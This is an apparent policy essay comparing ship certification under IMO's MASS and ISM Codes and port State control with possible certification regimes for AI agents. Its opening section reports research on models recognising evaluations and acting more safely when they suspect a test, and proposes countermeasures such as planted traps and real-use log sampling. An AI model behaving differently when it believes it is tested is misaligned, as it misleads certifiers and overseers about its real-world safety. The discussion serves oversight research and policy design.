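A ship's owner and crew may behave better when a surveyor is on board, but the ship itself doesn't. Software can be programmed to behave better during a test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can detect tests even when nobody has programmed them to.

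Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model up to five questions about which kind a record was. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest did best. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, has since had several successors.

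These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which is probably more than it does unprompted. They also depend on the model answering honestly. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. The choice of records matters, because differences between the models that produced them explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

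Models recognize tests less often when unprompted, and the rate varies greatly. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks, either as a single question or as continuous control of a simulated robot. The models' visible reasoning suggested that they suspected a test in 19% of the single-question episodes and 6% of the continuous ones. Most of these episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of suspicion. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) gathers measurements of models' internal activity, which can show recognition that a model never writes down. These measurements showed signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

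In contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested in its experiments. But it treats that rate as a lower bound on how often they recognised a test, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

Certifiers need to know whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obviously dangerous task is more likely both to look like a test and to be refused. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a simulated test, then poured the liquid it had been told to pour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments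 in which researchers directly raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

If recognising a test caused the gap in unsafe actions that *SayDo* reports, and a model recognised every test, a certifier would measure a 24% rate of unsafe actions for a system that acted unsafely 39% of the time in use. Agents are easier to retest than ships, but more tests would only make the certifier more confident in the wrong rate.

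Regulators dealt with the diesel cars by measuring emissions on the road, and the European Union made such tests compulsory for new models from 2017. A certifier of agents could similarly sample logs of real work and compare the error rate with the one in the tests. Planting a few harmless traps among an agent's ordinary jobs would also help. Neither method can be used before the agent starts work, so they suit a provisional certificate better than a final one. For tests before the agent starts work, Li and colleagues recommend reporting how easily models recognise each test next to its results. Anyone basing a safety argument on a test that models easily recognise would then have to account for the possibility that the model behaves differently in use.

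### What would an agent have to equal?

Under the Code, a MASS should be as safe as a conventional ship. That standard is vague, but a flag State can interpret it by reading the rules for conventional ships, whereas there is no conventional AI agent to use as a baseline. Lassiter and Bent note that researchers don't share a definition of the term, and that leading companies stress different properties when describing their own agents. They also found no standard collection of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics, and are building one. Even finance, with its long experience of managing risk, has little to compare an agent with. Hsu and colleagues point out that US banking agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of their April 2026 guidance on model risk.

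The obvious benchmark for an agent is the person who used to do the job. This works for some jobs, such as paying bills, where a company can count how often its clerks pay the wrong one. But a clerk who pays 50 bills a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake about once every 20 working days, while an agent with the same error rate that pays 5,000 bills a day makes five mistakes a day. Whether the agent is "as safe as" the clerk depends on whether the regulator counts mistakes per bill or per day. The clerk might also have noticed the second odd invoice and stopped. Some agents do work that nobody did before, so there is no human error rate to compare with theirs.

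Comparing each version with the last one is easy and gives some protection against sudden decline, but it doesn't show whether the first version was good enough.

Hsu and colleagues mostly avoid the comparison by setting floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. An agent that fails one gets no Profile, however good its average performance. For example, a floor might require that the agent never move money above its limit in any test. This is a clearer rule than equivalence, and a bank and its regulator can agree on it without knowing how safe a human is. But floors cover only the failures that somebody thought of, whereas a comparison of total losses would also include unexpected ones. Hsu and colleagues also plan a benchmark that would compare firms' agents in a shared environment with hidden, changing scenarios, though they acknowledge that it needs more work. If many firms took part,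 it might eventually show what an ordinary agent is like.

### Certifying the company

A company has a legal name and changes more slowly than its software, and shipping has certified companies for almost thirty years. In March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, but the inquiry also blamed every level of the company's management. IMO responded with the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory in stages from 1998.

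Under the ISM Code, the company that operates a ship writes a safety management system. It sets out who is responsible for what, how crews report accidents and near misses, how the company maintains its ships and prepares for emergencies, and how it audits itself. The company also names a person ashore who has direct access to the highest level of management. Auditors for the flag State visit the office and, if the system works, issue a Document of Compliance for particular types of ship. The document lasts up to five years, with a check every year. Auditors then board each ship, and if the crew follows the system, the ship gets its own Safety Management Certificate. If the company loses its document, its ships lose their certificates.

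Chapter 11 of the MASS Code extends this to autonomous and remote operations. The operating company adds procedures for them to its existing system, including how to respond to cyberattacks and how people stay in contact with the ship. Under Section 11.3, a separate firm that runs one or more remote operations centres can instead, with the flag State's agreement, have its own safety management system and Document of Compliance, plus a management certificate for each centre. This partly makes up for the fact that no one certifies a centre as a whole, though the Code doesn't specify how it works when the centre's ships fly three different flags.

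A certificate for a company's AI procedures would hold up much better than a product certificate when models change every few weeks, because a sound procedure for changing models stays sound after the change. It would also make the company keep a list of what it runs. Hsu and colleagues observe that many financial institutions struggle to say which agents they use, what those agents may do and how they are contained. An auditor could ask for the list, pick a model from it, and time how long the company takes to stop every copy.

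Auditing the company also makes it practical to check large numbers of agents. If each of the 20,000 BNY employees who build agents made one, an auditor who spent an hour on each agent would need about ten years. An auditor who checked 60 at random and found no serious faults could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than one in 20 had a serious fault. That would be a reasonable check on most agents, but those that release payments should have certificates of their own.

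A company's certificate can't show that any particular agent is competent, and a certified company can still be badly run. The American cargo ship El Faro sank in a hurricane in October 2015, killing all 33 people on board. The ship and its operator held their ISM certificates, yet US investigators listed the company's inadequate oversight and safety management system among the contributing causes. The ISM Code also works alongside detailed inspections of each ship's hull, engine and lifeboats. If AI companies had only management certificates, there would be no equivalent inspection of their agents.

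The ISM Code covers the company that operates a ship, but not the shipyard or the firm that wrote the navigation software. Under the same rule for AI agents, the hotel company, with its 40 employees, would have to get certified, while a flaw in the model could affect every customer of the developer. The ISM Code helps small operators by letting an owner hand responsibility for running a ship to a management company. A specialist firm could likewise run agents for 50 hotels and hold the certificate for all of them. Developers would need a separate certificate, with audits of how they test models, warn customers of changes and withdraw faulty versions.

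A shipping company that loses its Document of Compliance has to stop its ships, but a developer that lost its certificate might have to switch off agents in thousands of businesses at once. Regulators would probably hesitate to force that, and developers would know it. Limiting certificates by type of work, as the ISM Code does by type of ship, would let a regulator stop a developer's payment agents and leave its translation agents running.

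Arbel and colleagues propose a different kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and an action would legally count as the company's only if it had a secure digital certificate. A public register would list the owners, which settles thin identity. For thick identity, they rely on the AI manager's self-interest. The manager needs the company's money and computing power to reach its goals, so it should give control only to systems that share them. The register and the digital certificate would be useful to any certifier. The rest of the proposal is less suited to company audits, because ISM auditors learn a great deal by questioning staff, and an A-corp's staff would be models that might recognise an audit.

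## Who would issue certificates for AI agents, and why would others accept them?

Ship certificates are useful because countries accept each other's. A ship registered in Liberia can unload in Rotterdam without a full Dutch survey. AI agents cross borders even more easily than ships. The hotel booking company's agent might run on an American model and email guests in Japan, so a certificate recognized only in the company's own country would be of limited use.

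In shipping, flag States issue the certificates, classification societies do most of the surveying, and port States catch many of the ships that should have failed their surveys. AI companies are starting to hire organizations similar to classification societies, but nobody inspects foreign AI agents the way a port inspects foreign ships.

### Why a port accepts a foreign certificate

SOLAS requires each member country to treat other members' safety certificates as its own. In return, the flag State guarantees that the survey was complete.

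Ports have a safeguard called port State control, which lets their inspectors board visiting ships. If inspectors have clear grounds to believe that a ship doesn't match its certificates, they can examine it more closely and detain it until the owner fixes the problem. European countries began to do this jointly after the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz ran aground off Brittany in 1978 and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Fourteen of them signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) in 1982, and similar groups now cover most of the world's coasts.

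According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its members made 16,474 inspections in 2025. They found faults in 60% of them, detained the ship in 688 (4.18%), and banned 19 ships from their ports. The Tokyo MoU, the equivalent group in the Asia-Pacific, made 35,546 inspections of 19,980 ships, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*.

Paris MoU members pool their inspection results and inspect riskier ships more often. A flag with a good record therefore saves an owner time in port, which gives registers a commercial reason to be strict.

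IMO also audits its member States, and these audits have been compulsory since 2016. It continues to audit classification societies' rules as well. Soon after the Indonesian society had to correct ten non-conformities, a separate audit of 14 societies found another in its rules. The committee still confirmed that all 14 complied, and invited the Indonesian society to submit a plan for correcting the fault. During the debate, IMO recorded a request to clarify whether the audit team's recommendations are binding.

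IMO can't close a register or detain a ship, so its audits have the most effect when ports act on them. Under the Paris MoU's rules, a ship can count as low-risk only if its flag State has gone through IMO's audit and has a good detention record. Requiring both seems wise, since an audit mostly examines a State's laws and procedures, while detentions show what condition its ships are in.

### Lenient registers and paying customers

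A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country that will accept it. UNCLOS calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag State but doesn't define one. Registers compete for owners on fees, taxes and crewing rules, and some compete on leniency.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | Paris MoU list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 548 | 10 | 1.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 1,657 | 55 | 3.3% | White |
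| Liberia | 2,221 | 105 | 4.7% | White |
| Panama | 1,891 | 103 | 5.4% | White |
| Comoros | 89 | 21 | 23.6% | Black |
| Tanzania | 85 | 24 | 28.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 35 | 12 | 34.3% | Black |

The Marshall Islands, Liberia and Panama all register foreign-owned ships, and ships under their flags accounted for 35% of the inspections. The Marshall Islands did better than average, so an open register isn't necessarily lax.

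Detention rates also depend on things other than the flag. Inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections and container ships in 2.0%, so a register full of old general cargo ships will look bad even if its surveyors are competent. Cameroon's rate is based on only 35 inspections, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 51%. Inspectors may differ too. IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025* gives a rate of 9.07% for the Black Sea, more than double the Paris figure, though the two groups may not calculate it the same way.

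To compare large and small flags, Paris MoU applies a formula to three years of results. It treats 7% as the highest acceptable detention rate. A flag with N inspections goes on the White List if it has fewer detentions than

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

and on the Black List if it has more than the same expression with both minus signs changed to plus. Flags in between are grey. The figure 1.645 means that a flag whose true rate is 7% has only about a 5% chance of making the White List by luck.

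Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections from 2023 to 2025, which qualified it for the White List because its limit was 369. Its detention rate of 5.9% was still well above the average of about 4%. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections, against a Black List limit of 15. The lists are good at identifying terrible flags, but a place on the White List is weak evidence that a flag is better than its competitors.

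Classification societies have a conflict of interest because the owners whose ships they inspect pay them. If a society demands expensive repairs, the owner can look for another. Members of IACS, the main association of societies, have to pass on outstanding repair demands when a ship moves between them, but an owner can go to a society outside IACS.

The tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany in 1999 with a valid certificate from the Italian classification society RINA. A French court convicted RINA in 2008, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA's record is now good. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors held it responsible for 25 detentions in 6,878 inspections.

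The Paris MoU publishes these figures for every society with enough inspections. DNV had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or 0.14%. The Bulgarian Register of Shipping had 11 in 273, or 4.0%, about 28 times as high. Customers, insurers and flag States can look up these rates, which probably does more to keep societies honest than the rule that they should be independent.

Port inspections miss ships that never come into port. The Paris MoU reports that substandard ships pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. It is also worried about fraudulent certificates and "false flags", where a ship claims a registration it doesn't have.

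### What autonomy adds

SOLAS doesn't yet oblige a port to accept a MASS Safety Certificate, because the Code is voluntary. In the resolution adopting the Code, IMO "urges" governments to facilitate the operation of autonomous ships if they are satisfied that the ship complies with the Code and with any additional measures needed for safety in their own jurisdictions. A coastal country could ask for an escort tug or a crew on board, and a ship could face different conditions in each country it visits. In May, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships, which the resolution largely recognizes.

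A coastal State might also object to an autonomous ship that is only passing through. Under UNCLOS, foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a country's territorial waters. Friedman argues that an autonomous ship could put this right at risk by unintentionally gathering information or interfering with the coastal State's communications. The argument seems weak, because UNCLOS refers to acts "aimed at" these things. Even so, an autonomous ship's cameras record whatever is around them, and a government could cite this to keep such ships away from a naval base.

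Changing flags is also more complicated for an autonomous ship. Ordinary SOLAS certificates and MASS certificates both lapse when a ship changes flag. For an ordinary ship, the new flag State mostly applies the same detailed rules on steel and lifeboats as the old one. For an autonomous ship, the old flag State and the applicant agreed many of the criteria between themselves, so the new flag State has to rely on their work or start again. SOLAS requires the old flag State to send copies of the ship's certificates and any available survey reports if the new one asks within three months. The Code doesn't repeat this duty or extend it to the risk assessment and test results, which the new flag State would need most.

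An owner could exploit this. If one flag State insists that the invented container ship keep a crew on board in heavier traffic, the owner could find another that doesn't, and a port would see a valid certificate either way. The Code doesn't call for a flag State to tell others that it refused an application or why. A shared list of refusals would be easy to add to the binding version.

A port inspector can't examine the whole of an autonomous ship. On an ordinary ship, an inspector who doubts the crew's competence can ask for a fire drill. If the ship has no crew, the people to question are at a remote operations centre, which may be in a third country. The inspector could read the ship's logs and ask the centre to demonstrate a transfer of control by video. But while the ship is tied to a quay, the inspector can't test whether its software avoids other vessels. Ports will have to trust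 the flag State more than they do now, even though nobody has had much time to test its criteria.

At the May session, delegations pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. These flag States will probably delegate most of the work to a few large classification societies, which is reasonable if someone in the national authority can still tell when a society is wrong.

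Paragraph 5.5.3, under which the flag State issues provisional certificates, does not mention the coastal State's consent to tests in its waters. A sensible flag State would get that consent in writing first.

### Certifying countries

Three years before IMO adopted the Code, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed this kind of system for AI, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries and leave national regulators to deal with companies. The proposal drew on IMO and two other bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee aviation safety. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short, which makes banks more cautious about doing business there.

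Under the proposal, certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Applying these bans could be a condition of certification, so a country that didn't apply them would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues point out that this reverses the usual enforcement problem, because countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

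It would also let a country keep foreign inspectors, who might pass on secrets, out of its leading AI labs, because national regulators would inspect the companies. A country without its own experts could ask the organization to monitor companies for it. Many flag States could use a service like that for autonomous ships.

The import ban would be hard to apply. A port inspector can see a ship, but a customs officer can't tell whether AI from an uncertified country wrote some of a washing machine's software. A regulator could ask manufacturers to declare which AI systems they used, but it would have few ways to check. Banning access to an AI service would be easier, because a government can order companies not to buy it. People could still download models with public weights, though.

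The plan by Trager and colleagues depended on countries agreeing on minimum standards. More than three years later, the organization they proposed does not exist and countries have still not agreed on the standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms, but differ on almost everything else. Seventeen define which general-purpose AI they cover. Fifteen of these describe the models or name the kind of content they produce, and only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore be covered in one jurisdiction but not in another.

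Agreement on subject matter is still a start, since IMO's members also agreed on what the MASS Code should cover long before they agreed on its wording. But the mapping leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Trager and colleagues suggested that a small group of countries could begin and let others join later. That could work if the group included enough of the developers' customers, because developers would have to meet its requirements to sell there, just as ships trading with Europe have to satisfy European ports whatever flag they fly.

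If anyone sets up the organization, it should copy the Paris MoU's practice of combining audits with results, because a country with an excellent law and a well-staffed regulator could pass an audit while its companies' agents caused trouble abroad.

### Who checks AI systems now

An earlier review, *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021), found that AI certification consisted mainly of companies certifying themselves and third parties certifying systems, people or organisations. It described two common failures, in which a company displays the certificate without meeting the programme's requirements, or meets them all without achieving the programme's aim. Shipping has had both problems, and anyone designing a scheme for AI agents should expect them.

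Outside checks on the largest AI companies are now expanding, partly because of the White House. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have signed a voluntary accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes its layers of oversight, which include internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the board, and reports that the White House is considering making it binding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the six have agreed to do the following:

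- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors would presumably check. Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A classification society also works for the company whose ship it inspects, but it checks the ship against published rules that apply to its other customers too.

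AI auditors' independence will be harder to protect than a classification society's. DNV classes thousands of ships and can lose an owner who objects to its findings without much harm. An auditor specialising in the most advanced AI may have only six possible clients. Nobody publishes a record of how often each auditor's clients turn out to have serious problems, so an auditor that is too lenient has little to fear until something goes badly wrong.

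The outside organisations that have evaluated OpenAI's models and monitoring are in a similar position. They know far more about those systems than a port inspector knows about a ship, but they have access because OpenAI invited them.

Governments test models too. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before release. The current US centre is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, where "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Government officials don't depend on a developer's fees, which is an advantage over a private auditor. But in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, raising concerns about its independence. Foreign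 governments would have to decide whether a good result from CAISSI reflected the tests or American policy.

The White House also has a task force on AI. In October it told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). If the task force shares those reports, they could eventually provide the kind of data that ports have on ships.

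The European Union has the arrangement closest to shipping's. Under the EU AI Act, a government-approved private body called a notified body can certify a high-risk system, and the certificate counts in every member country. The provider pays for the assessment, as a shipowner does. But among the uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, only some biometric systems need a notified body. The provider assesses its own system for most of the others, including recruitment and credit scoring.

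### The missing port inspector

Most of shipping's roles have a partial counterpart in AI.

| Role in shipping | Nearest counterpart for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IMO, which writes the standard and audits States | The organization proposed by Trager and colleagues | It doesn't exist |
| Flag State, which issues the certificate and answers for it | Government testing centres | They issue no certificate that other countries accept |
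| Classification society, which surveys for a fee | External auditors, notified bodies | Outside the EU, common rules and a public record of results |
| Port State, which inspects foreign ships and detains bad ones | The EU's market surveillance authorities, on paper | Routine inspections and shared results |

It isn't obvious which country would be an AI agent's flag State. UNCLOS allows a ship only one flag at a time, but a hotel company using an agent could be in Portugal, the model's developer in California, and the computers running the agent in Ireland. The company's country seems the best choice, because a certificate should cover the whole deployment and the company is responsible for the deployment there. The developer's country could certify the model, and Portugal could rely on that as a flag State relies on an engine maker's certificate.

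Of the roles in shipping, the port State's has the weakest counterpart for AI agents. The EU AI Act lets national authorities investigate any system on the European market, whatever its country of origin, and order its provider to fix or withdraw it. But these authorities act mainly on products they have reason to suspect. No authority routinely inspects foreign agents in use, compares them with their certificates and publishes the results by issuer.

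The companies whose systems agents visit could do much of the inspecting. An online marketplace or a payment network handles agents from many owners and can turn any of them away. It could check each agent's certificate automatically and give a small sample of agents a harmless test, such as a message that falsely claims to carry their user's approval. If a marketplace had 100,000 agent visits a day and tested one in 100, it would make 1,000 inspections a day, about 22 times as many as all members of the Paris MoU combined.

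The Paris MoU's formula could then be used to rate the issuers. If 1% were the highest acceptable failure rate and an issuer's agents had taken 2,000 tests, the issuer would make the White List with 12 failures or fewer and the Black List with 28 or more. The marketplace could test agents from poorly rated issuers more often. Some agents would recognise the tests and behave better, so the true failure rate could be higher than the measured one, but the ratings would still identify issuers whose agents fail the tests anyway.

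Agents that stay on their owner's computers would escape outside inspection, like ships that never call at a port. Forged certificates should be less of a problem than at sea, because any computer can check an issuer's digital signature.

Marketplaces would also have a conflict of interest. One that sells its own shopping agent could fail its rivals' agents and call it a safety measure. A shipowner can appeal a detention, and SOLAS entitles a ship to compensation if a port detains it unduly. A small developer whose agent a marketplace blocked would need similar rights, which a government would have to create.
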